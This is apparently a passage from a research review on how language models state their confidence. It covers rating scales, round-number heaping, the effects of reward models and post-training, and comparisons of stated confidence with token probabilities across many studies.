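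Token probabilities come from the fully trained network, so the check would give the same 92.4% whether the preference came from stock phrases, rounding or post-training. Dai and Wang did not compare the models at different stages of training or change their training text.

### Whether a scale from 0 to 20 works better

If models use only a few of the 101 available numbers, a shorter scale might lose nothing and could even help. Dai and Wang compared scales using meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

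One first picks a cut-off, such as 90%, and calls everything above it high confidence. Let $H$ be the share of right answers with high confidence and $F$ the share of wrong answers with high confidence. In the simple form that Dai and Wang give,

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, and a share of 84% becomes about 1. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1. If the two shares are equal, it is 0, and high confidence is no sign that an answer is right.

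The comparison included a seventh model, the older Llama 3 8B. These are the averages over all seven:

| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average meta-d′ | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

Every model did best on the scale from 0 to 20. The gains over the standard scale ranged from 0.03 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.12 for Qwen3-30B. The expected calibration error also fell by 0.02 to 0.04 in the six main models.

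The average gain of 0.08 is small. If half of the wrong answers had high confidence on both scales, the share of right answers with high confidence would rise from about 93.4% to 94.4%.

The shorter scale does little harm because each of its steps is worth five percentage points, so a model that rounds to multiples of five on the standard scale can make all the same distinctions. It is less clear why the shorter scale does better. The numbers 18, 19 and 20 may differ less in familiarity than 94, 95 and 96 do, which would give the model's internal estimate more influence over its choice. Consistent with this, only 61.3% of GPT-5.2's replies on MMLU were multiples of five on the shorter scale, though that is still well above the 24% expected by chance.

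Raising the bottom of the scale had a much larger effect. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2, from 1.22 to 0.85 for Qwen3-30B, and by between 0.30 and 0.46 for the other four models. Starting the scale at 20 made little difference.

A model that reports 90, 95 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100 should report 96, 98 and 100 on a scale from 60 to 100, but the models clustered their replies in a narrow range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies covered only 3.1% of the scale, or slightly more than one point. With so little variation, the numbers could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones.

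Dai and Wang recommend the scale from 0 to 20, and they found the same advantage with other sampling settings and, for GPT-5.2, with two other prompts. But the effect is small and the AUROC figures are inconsistent, so it should be treated with caution. Their other main measure is the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. Normally d′ describes how well someone performs the task itself, but they define it, like meta-d′, in terms of the confidence numbers, which makes the ratio hard to interpret. The damage from the 60–100 scale is about five times as large as the average gain from the 0–20 scale, so it is less likely to be an artefact.

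Shorter scales can also make probability estimates worse. Jhang gave four models problems whose correct probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. On 0–13 and 0–15 scales, their average error was 6.8 to 11.5 percentage points higher than on a 0–100 scale. The coarser steps explain only a little of this, because rounding to a whole number on the 0–13 scale adds an average error of about two points. The models probably had trouble converting percentages to an unfamiliar scale. In an earlier part of the study, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, had average errors below half a point on every scale.

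Jhang did not test a scale from 0 to 20, where conversion only requires dividing by five. The two studies also measured different things. A model can rank its answers well just by giving higher numbers to the ones that are more likely to be right, but to state a correct probability, it must also convert that probability to the scale accurately. A shorter scale could therefore improve the ranking while making the stated probabilities less accurate.

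### Forecasts of 50% and very small probabilities

People mostly use "fifty-fifty" and "one in a million" about events, so a model's forecasts are a good place to look for these phrases. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier research in which typical human forecasters tended to use multiples of ten, while "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record, were the most likely to give probabilities to the nearest percentage point.

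No one seems to have published comparable figures on how often models forecast exactly 50%, or on whether their very small probabilities cluster at powers of ten, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

The closest evidence on how often models answer 50% comes from *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,007 forecasts from 12 models on 31 real events and allowed answers with up to two decimal places. The forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 99.5%, with a median of 60%, though only 14 of the 31 events happened. Given that median, at most half of the forecasts could have been 50%, but 50% could still have been far more common than 49% or 51%.

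*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that told models not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers". The researchers evidently suspected that models do this, but the prompt was designed to improve forecasts, so it doesn't show how often models report any particular number.

The one example for small probabilities comes from Jhang. GPT-6.1 answered 2% when asked how likely it was that a man who spends his weekends watching birds both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. These are all simple numbers, but only 1% is a power of ten. A single example can't establish a pattern, and asking for five estimates encouraged the model to spread them out.

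Forecasting tournaments could supply far more data, but their records may not show the numbers that the models originally gave. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 38% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament capped their predictions at a minimum or maximum. A cluster of predictions at 1% could therefore come from a limit that a programmer set. A proper count would need the models' original replies to questions that allowed answers in decimals or as "one in N".

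## Which stage of training sets the number

Pre-training on raw text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies, and continues with training that favours some of the model's own replies over others. If models pick up their confidence numbers from stock phrases in raw text, a base model should already favour those numbers. But if models state high numbers because training rewards confident replies, that tendency should appear or grow during post-training.

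### Tracing stated confidence to training texts

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence back to particular training texts. Their method, TracVC, needs access to the training data, so they mainly studied three OLMo models, whose developers publish it. They used 4,817 questions from five sets and took these steps for each question:

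1. The model answers the question. A second prompt asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0.
2. A search engine finds the ten training texts that best match the words of the question and answer (content texts). It also finds the ten that best match the words of the confidence request and the stated number (confidence texts).
3. The researchers estimate how strongly each of the 20 texts influences the model in this exchange.
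4. They compare every content text with every confidence text, which makes 100 pairs, and count which of the two has more influence.

The third step uses gradients. A gradient describes how a model's prediction error on a text would change if one slightly adjusted the numbers inside the model. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one should also make the model better at predicting the other. TracVC measures the similarity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

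$$\psi(d) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert}$$

Here $g_d$ is the gradient for the training text $d$, and $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient for the whole exchange, from the question to the stated number. The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. With $T_i$ for the content texts and $F_i$ for the confidence texts of question $i$, the final ratio is

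$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{t \in T_i,\, f \in F_i} \mathbf{1}[\psi(t) > \psi(f)]}{\sum_i \sum_{t \in T_i,\, f \in F_i} \mathbf{1}[\psi(t) < \psi(f)]}$$

A ratio above 1 means content texts win more often than they lose. If they won 40 of 100 pairs and lost 60, the ratio would be 0.67.

| Model | Pre-training texts | Post-training texts | Both | Both, leaving out the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
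| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

Confidence texts won about 56% of the comparisons in OLMo2-13B, while content texts won about 59% in OLMo2-7B, so neither majority was large. The larger model did not rely more on content, but one model of each size is not enough to show that size made the difference.

Post-training had mixed effects. Xia and colleagues studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These stages raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and a Llama 3.1 model but lowered it for both OLMo 2 models. The ratio generally stayed on the same side of 1, which the researchers took as a hint that pre-training determines which kind of text dominates. This evidence is weak because they used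 only post-training texts for the comparison.

A more basic problem is that the ratios hardly depend on the stated number. When Xia and colleagues left the number out of the exchange to check that their method was robust, the ratios hardly changed (last column of the table). Most of the gradient seems to come from the question, the answer and the wording of the request, so the method does little to explain why a model wrote 0.95 and not 0.80.

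The result also depends on how one summarises the influence scores. In more than half of the cases for OLMo2-13B, the most influential text was a confidence text from pre-training, which agrees with the ratio. But on average, its content texts had more influence than its confidence texts. For OLMo-7B, the most influential text was also usually a confidence text, although the ratio favours content.

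Other limits come from shortcuts that reduce the computation the method needs. It computes gradients only for the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. Later layers affect these gradients, but the method ignores how training would change those layers. The search relies on shared words, so it can miss a relevant text that uses different ones. The researchers searched for pre-training texts in a corpus called Dolma 1.7, though the developers of OLMo 2 mainly used a newer mixture, OLMo-Mix-1124.

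TracVC did not test stock phrases directly. A search for words such as "probability", "answer" and "correct" could easily return statistics exercises and miss "ninety-nine percent sure". In the doctoral thesis *Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness*, Xia (2026) concludes that models may learn to express confidence from linguistic patterns instead of evidence about the content. That is a possible reading of the result for OLMo2-13B, but the ratios for the other two models suggest the opposite.

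### Reward models and high confidence

The main rival explanation is that post-training rewards confident wording. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident replies, the language model should learn to sound confident.

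Leng, Huang and colleagues tested reward models for this bias in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and made two copies of each reply. They added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was the worse one of its pair.

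Newer reward models still have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including some of the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it began with "The answer is" than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

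Fein and colleagues also added the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct and incorrect answers. The correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the answer was correct ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. They used words because some reward models gave higher scores to particular points on a numeric scale. A language model could therefore learn to state certain numbers more often from its reward model as well as from text.

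*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Human raters marked down hedges but did not favour expressions of certainty. A model trained on such rewards should drop "I think" without adding "I'm ninety-nine percent sure". But if a prompt requires a number, the model can't give a plain statement, and a number near the top of the scale may be the closest substitute.

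Ulmer and colleagues interpret the two findings from 2024 as a sign that human-feedback training amplifies overconfidence. Testing this requires examining the language model after training with the reward, which Leng and colleagues did with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they did not ask for a confidence score in any training prompt. In a second version, they asked for one in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same biased reward model.

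They do not list average stated confidence, but one can estimate it by adding the expected calibration error to the accuracy. This sum is exact if the model is overconfident at every level, and too high if it is underconfident at some levels. These are the estimates for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | SciQ (science) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional subjects |
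|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 97% | 93% | 87% | 91% |
| Plus ordinary reinforcement learning | 98% | 94% | 89% | 91% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with confidence requests | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

By this estimate, ordinary reinforcement learning raised confidence by at most two points. When the training included confidence requests, the model gave the top score almost every time, and its AUROC on these four sets was between 0.50 and 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

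Leng and colleagues then kept the confidence requests but corrected the reward model so that it favoured low confidence after poor replies. Calibration error on CommonsenseQA was 0.121 with the corrected reward model, compared with 0.222 with the original. Since only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that a biased reward can push stated confidence to the top of the scale. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B, whose estimated average stated confidence on CommonsenseQA was 95% with or without the requests.

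The evidence is less clear that ordinary human-feedback training makes calibration worse. Leng and colleagues describe worse calibration as their general result, but for Llama 3 8B the calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. By the same estimate as before, average confidence was already about 98% after supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning had little room to raise it.

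### Models before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows the combined effect of all the later training stages. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, made this comparison for three pairs of models. They took each model's most likely answer, then prompted the model for the probability that this answer was correct. These are their results for ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.

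| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Average stated confidence, before → after | Calibration error of stated confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6% → 81.6% | 49.6% → 60.4% | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% → 83.4% | 76.6% → 93.8% | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |

Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons (three models on three sets of questions). For Llama on ARC-Easy, it rose by 41 points with no change in accuracy. Calibration still improved in six of the nine, because the base models had mostly stated confidence that was too low.

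The base Llama model's stated confidence averaged 49.2%, 48.2% and 46.8% on the three sets, though its accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 82.2%. The model could have been using 0.5 as a stock answer, much as people say "fifty-fifty", and writing it nearly every time. It could also have spread its numbers between 0.3 and 0.7. Proskurina and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell which it did. Base models also have little practice in answering direct requests, so their replies may not reflect any stable habit. If the base model did overuse 0.5, post-training largely removed the habit.

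*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that post-training worsened the calibration of stated percentages in all six pairs of models tested. The average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in their chat format. Without the chat format, the post-trained models still averaged 0.55, so most of the increase came from training rather than the format.

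The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Proskurina and colleagues asked for a model's confidence in the answer it had chosen, which was usually right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for its confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, three of which were wrong. Raising every stated confidence reduces the error in the first test if the numbers were too low, and increases it in the second. On that second test, Gemma 3 4B had an error of 0.71 after post-training, close to the 0.75 that a model would get by stating 100% for every option.

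Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own, with differences ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. If the models were copying a stock phrase regardless of context, they would state the same number in both cases. Models learn the roles of user and assistant mainly in post-training, so post-training is a likely source of the difference, but the researchers did not compare base models in this test.

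Stated confidence seems to depend partly on what a model learns before post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activation patterns taken from base models could raise or lower the confidence stated by their post-trained versions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of the parts of a model that inflate stated confidence, suggests that post-training may strengthen a bias toward high confidence, but leaves comparing successive training stages to future work.

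### Why the same few numbers persist

Post-training could also increase heaping by making the model's choice of tokens less varied, even if training doesn't reward high numbers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of base and post-trained models on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

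Huang and colleagues also followed one Llama model through successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed its choice of first token, and preference training then widened the gap between the most likely token and the others. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, on identical training data, supervised fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. In both studies, the training or the test concerned answers and labels, not written confidence numbers.

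If the same narrowing affects confidence numbers, it would favour whichever number was already most likely. Suppose a base model writes 95 with probability 0.45, 90 with probability 0.35 and 80 with probability 0.20. If post-training tripled the differences between their logits, the probabilities would become 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06. The model would write 95 more often, even though the training had not rewarded 95 or high numbers in general.

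Once a model states only a few confidence values, further training may not easily add others. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B and sampled ten replies per problem. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered high even when the answers were wrong.

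They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that pays for calibration as well as correct answers:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve, because the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few dominant numbers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

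Wang and colleagues explain this with a property of reinforcement learning. A model learns only from the replies it samples, so a number that it almost never writes gets almost no chance to earn a reward. If $\eta_i$ is the logit of a number, $\pi_i$ its probability, $u_i$ its expected reward for calibration and $J$ the average of that reward over all numbers, the push on the logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

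Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right and can write only 95 or 60. The better choice is 60. If the model writes 60 once in 1,000 replies, the push towards 60 is about 0.00012. If it writes 60 in 30% of replies, the push is about 0.026, or 210 times as strong.

The result shows that this kind of training can leave a model's set of favourite numbers in place. It doesn't show where those numbers came from, because Wang and colleagues started with reasoning models that had already gone through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning can change the set, since they improved calibration by first fine-tuning the models on examples with a wide spread of confidence numbers.

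### A menu from raw text and a push towards the top

Pretraining on raw text plausibly teaches the model to use familiar numbers, such as 50, 90, 95 and 100, and post-training then pushes it towards the higher ones. A reward for high confidence would strengthen 95 and 100 much more than 97, because the model already writes those two often and rarely tries 97. This would explain why the numbers are both high and round.

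There is stronger evidence that post-training rewards raise stated confidence than there is for where the stock phrases come from. Researchers have measured reward models' bias toward high stated confidence and the rise in average stated confidence after post-training. Leng and colleagues showed in a controlled comparison that changing the reward changes the calibration of the stated numbers. Researchers can only infer how much such rewards contributed to the confidence of current commercial models, because the developers do not publish the training data or the intermediate versions.

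The evidence that models' stock percentages come from pretraining is that their replies resemble counts of percentages in public corpora. None of the comparisons of base and post-trained models lists how often the base models wrote each number. The stock percentages could also come from fine-tuning examples, if the people who wrote them used "95%" more often than "93%". When models were asked for random numbers, instruction tuning changed which numbers they favoured, sometimes in opposite directions, so post-training probably also changes which percentages they use to state confidence.

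The OLMo models would allow a direct test, since their developers publish versions from each stage. One could give every version the same questions with fixed answers, ask for its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and record the probability it assigns to each number. If the base model already gave 90, 95 and 100 higher probability than nearby numbers, post-training could not be the original source of the heaping. If this pattern appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, the example replies would be the first thing to check. Even a clear pattern in the base model would not show that stock phrases caused it, because raw text also contains rounded estimates, statistics and software output.

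## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities

Comparing a model's stated confidence with the token probabilities of its answer might show whether some habit distorts the stated number. Suppose a model gives "1869" a probability of 0.60 and then states 95% confidence. Something other than that probability seems to have determined the 95. Researchers have made this comparison many times, but their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

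Correlation shows whether stated confidence rises and falls with logit-based confidence across answers. Unlike calibration and AUROC (the measure of ranking), it doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. A model's stated confidence can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What heaping does to each comparison

The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's $r$, is

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{x_i-\bar{x}}{s_x}\right)\left(\frac{y_i-\bar{y}}{s_y}\right)$$

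where $n$ is the number of answers, $x_i$ is the logit-based confidence for answer $i$, $y_i$ is the stated confidence, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$ measure how widely the values spread around those averages (each is the square root of the mean squared distance from the average). It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

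A hypothetical model can state only 90, 95 or 100 as its confidence, and it always picks the value nearest its logit-based confidence.

| Logit-based confidence | Stated confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | wrong |
| 70% | 90% | wrong |
| 80% | 90% | wrong |
| 88% | 90% | right |
| 91% | 90% | wrong |
| 94% | 95% | right |
| 95% | 95% | wrong |
| 96% | 95% | right |
| 98% | 100% | right |
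| 99% | 100% | right |

If the model could write any number, the correlation would be 1. With only three numbers, it is 0.54. Much of the drop comes from the first answer, for which the model states 90% confidence although its logit-based confidence is only 15%. Without that answer, the correlation would be 0.76.

The stated numbers mostly preserve the ranking of answers by logit-based confidence. The AUROC is 0.88 for the logit-based confidence and 0.84 for the stated numbers, because the model still never gives a lower number to an answer with a higher logit-based confidence. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 0.92. Stated numbers can therefore have a low Pearson correlation with logit-based confidence and still lose little of the useful information. Calibration does get worse, since average confidence rises from 82.6% to 93.5% and only half of the answers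 are right.

In the Amazon study of text classification, Merdjanovska and colleagues used digit probabilities to turn the few numbers Qwen3-32B stated into hundreds of different values. The new values had an average Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the numbers the model had written, and the AUROC hardly changed.

Stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers less well when nearly all answers get the same number. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 for models that mostly stated the maximum confidence. All of the separation came from the 3% to 13% of answers with lower stated confidence.

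### An early comparison with weak correlations

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, compared the two measures in four models: ChatGPT, GPT-Instruct, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The models answered factual questions in a few words and added "certain" or "uncertain", so they did not state numbers. For the token-based measure, the researchers averaged the negative logarithms of the answer's $n$ token probabilities:

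$$u = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(a_i \mid a_{<i})$$

A lower $u$ means higher confidence. All four models answered questions from Natural Questions, a dataset based on Google searches. The two OpenAI models also named the parents of celebrities (the Parent set) and, given a parent, named a child (the Child set). The Child set is harder because the parents are less famous.

The Spearman correlation between the confidence that models stated in words and their token-based confidence ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, depending partly on the questions. For GPT-Instruct, it was 0.38 on the Child set, 0.23 on Natural Questions and 0.13 on the Parent set.

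A choice between two words limits how strongly stated confidence can correlate with token-based confidence. Llama 2 labeled 19% of its answers "uncertain". Even if those had been the 19% with the lowest token-based confidence, the correlation would have been only about 0.7. The actual correlation was 0.24, so the two-word format explains some of the weakness, but far from all of it.

When Ni and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by token-based confidence and compared group averages, the correlation for ChatGPT on Natural Questions rose from 0.22 to 0.95. Averaging removes the variation between individual answers. The word "uncertain" became more common as token-based confidence fell, but it poorly predicted the token-based confidence of any one answer.

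Ni and colleagues concluded that token probabilities are generally a better guide to correctness than the model's stated confidence, but their main evidence is weaker than it looks. They used a fifth of the questions to choose a cut-off for $u$, treated answers on the confident side as "certain", and counted how often each measure matched the outcome. For Llama 2 on Natural Questions, token probabilities matched in 72.5% of cases and stated confidence in 45.1%. But Llama 2 answered only 29.6% of the questions correctly, so calling every answer uncertain would have matched in 70.4%. Much of the advantage came from tuning the cut-off, and stated confidence was not tuned in this way.

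Token probabilities still had a higher rank correlation with correctness, a measure that needs no cut-off, than confidence stated in words in six of eight comparisons. For ChatGPT on the Parent set, the correlations were 0.58 for token probabilities and 0.18 for stated confidence. Stated confidence had the higher correlation for Mistral on Natural Questions and for GPT-Instruct on the Child set.

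### How stated numbers can be better calibrated

A year earlier, Tian and colleagues had found that post-trained models' stated numbers were typically better calibrated. They based this on a comparison with sample agreement, because they could not read token probabilities from most of the models. They drew ten answers per question and used another language model to judge which ones meant the same thing.

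They measured calibration and selective accuracy, which reflects how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. Selective accuracy is the model's accuracy on its most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off for which answers to keep. The table shows their results for the trivia questions in TriviaQA.

| Model | Calibration error, samples | Calibration error, stated number | Selective accuracy, samples | Selective accuracy, stated number |
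|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated numbers had lower calibration error than token probabilities in all five models, but higher selective accuracy in only two. Across all three question sets, they did better in 12 of 15 comparisons on calibration and eight of 15 on selective accuracy. The evidence that stated numbers improved calibration is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they helped identify wrong answers. Selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are right, and the two methods could choose different answers to the same question.

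The result from Tian and colleagues fits with the later finding by Ni and colleagues, as Llama 2 70B shows. On TriviaQA, the model's stated numbers had half the calibration error of its token probabilities but were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Ni and colleagues never tested the calibration of their token-based measure, which must be converted before it can be read as a probability of being right. They also had models choose between two words to state their confidence, whereas Tian and colleagues allowed any number from 0 to 1.

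The token-based measures also differ, because counting samples by meaning combines different wordings of an answer, while $u$ applies to one wording. The spread of probability over paraphrases therefore can't be the main cause of the poor calibration that Tian and colleagues found in the sampled answers. Post-training is a more likely cause, since they found that human-feedback training had generally made the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated. For the two Claude models, the default sampling settings also excluded the less likely tokens, which makes samples agree more often and raises the apparent confidence.

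### The same answer after different prompts

The prompt used when measuring token probability can reverse the result of comparing it with stated confidence, even when the model, question and answer stay the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer four sets of questions and state a probability for each answer. They then kept the answers and stated probabilities fixed and measured each answer's token probability after different prompts.

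The answers' average token-based confidence was 0.149 when computed after the bare question and 0.732 when computed after the prompt that had produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, raising the AUROC of token-based confidence from 0.568 to 0.757. The stated numbers were the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702, so they ranked answers better than token probability did after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. Counting only clear differences, the better measure changed in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

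Most of the change in ranking came from telling the model to give only a short guess, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a sentence. If it would normally begin "The Suez Canal opened in", "1869" is an improbable first word even when the model has the year right.

The stated numbers were worse calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.433 against about 0.31 for the token-based measure after either prompt. Tian and colleagues found the opposite, even though Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' prompt for stated confidence. Kim and Kang tested much smaller models than GPT-4 and used a different token-based measure, so their result is not a failed replication, but it does show that stated numbers are not always better calibrated.

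### Thirty models, one answer at a time

In a larger study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or answering multiple-choice questions. They asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 10, and used the rescaled probability of the chosen option as the logit-based confidence.

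The average correlation between the two measures for individual answers was 0.135. When the researchers compared the average confidence for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. As in the earlier study, the relation was visible in averages but nearly absent in single answers, which are what a user has to judge.

The correlation between stated confidence and token probability varied widely between tasks. For one Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, it ranged from −0.09 on questions about cause and effect to 0.82 on questions about combined concepts. The two measures agreed well on a task that asked which option was a humorous misspelling of a film or band name, even though the models often answered incorrectly. Such agreement is not evidence that either measure is accurate, since both may depend on how familiar a name looks.

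Post-training had little effect on the correlation but made both measures less well calibrated. The table gives averages over tasks and models.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for individual answers | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Calibration error of logit-based confidence | 0.13–0.14 | 0.29 |

Logit-based confidence was better calibrated than stated confidence in base models, but after tuning the two were equally poorly calibrated. The rise in correlation was not statistically significant.

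Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the spread of the values. Where models stated more varied numbers, the correlation was higher, but the stated numbers were also further from the logit-based confidence. The standard deviation of the stated numbers fell from 1.23 points on the ten-point scale for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 0.71 for its Qwen3 counterpart. The average correlation fell from 0.34 for the Qwen2.5 generation to 0.22 for Qwen3. Heaping would produce this pattern, but a comparison between models can't show that it was the cause. The logit-based confidence of large tuned models also gathers near 1, which would lower the correlation even if the stated numbers did not heap.

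Remarks that gave no information about the question also changed stated confidence. In three models, praise such as "Your last answer was perfect" raised average confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 and lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and nonsense about a toaster also raised confidence. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer had no significant effect. Stated confidence is evidently not a direct readout of token probability, but repeating a fixed stock phrase wouldn't explain why praise changes it either.

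For free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy, a measure of how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. On TriviaQA, its correlation with stated confidence was between 0.15 and 0.59 for the tuned models. On questions about a passage of text, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.25. They averaged the stated confidence over the five samples, which removes some noise, so these values aren't directly comparable with those for classification.

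### Seven languages and three kinds of confidence

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* also considers how readers perceive a model's confidence. It tests 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language, and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the options, agreement among ten sampled answers, stated percentages and hedges such as "possibly C".

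To turn hedges into probabilities, the researchers asked seven to ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest chance that a phrase suggested. For English phrases, the average range was 39% to 61%. Japanese speakers gave lower values than most other speakers to phrases meant to express high confidence. A program then matched each hedge the models used to the most similar phrase that people had rated.

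On multiple-choice questions, the option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by sample agreement, hedges and finally stated percentages. The stated percentages seemed to cluster at multiples of five, such as 25, 50 and 75, and some were below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options. Calibration error was lowest in English, and the differences between languages remained after a correction for accuracy.

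The order changed when models had to answer without seeing the options. In a test of five instruction-tuned models, hedges had a lower calibration error than the average token probability (0.490 compared with 0.537). Both were poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.564 for hedges and 0.554 for token probability. The researchers attribute the change to fluency, answer length and common filler words, which affect token probabilities without making an answer more likely to be right. They did not test stated percentages in this setting.

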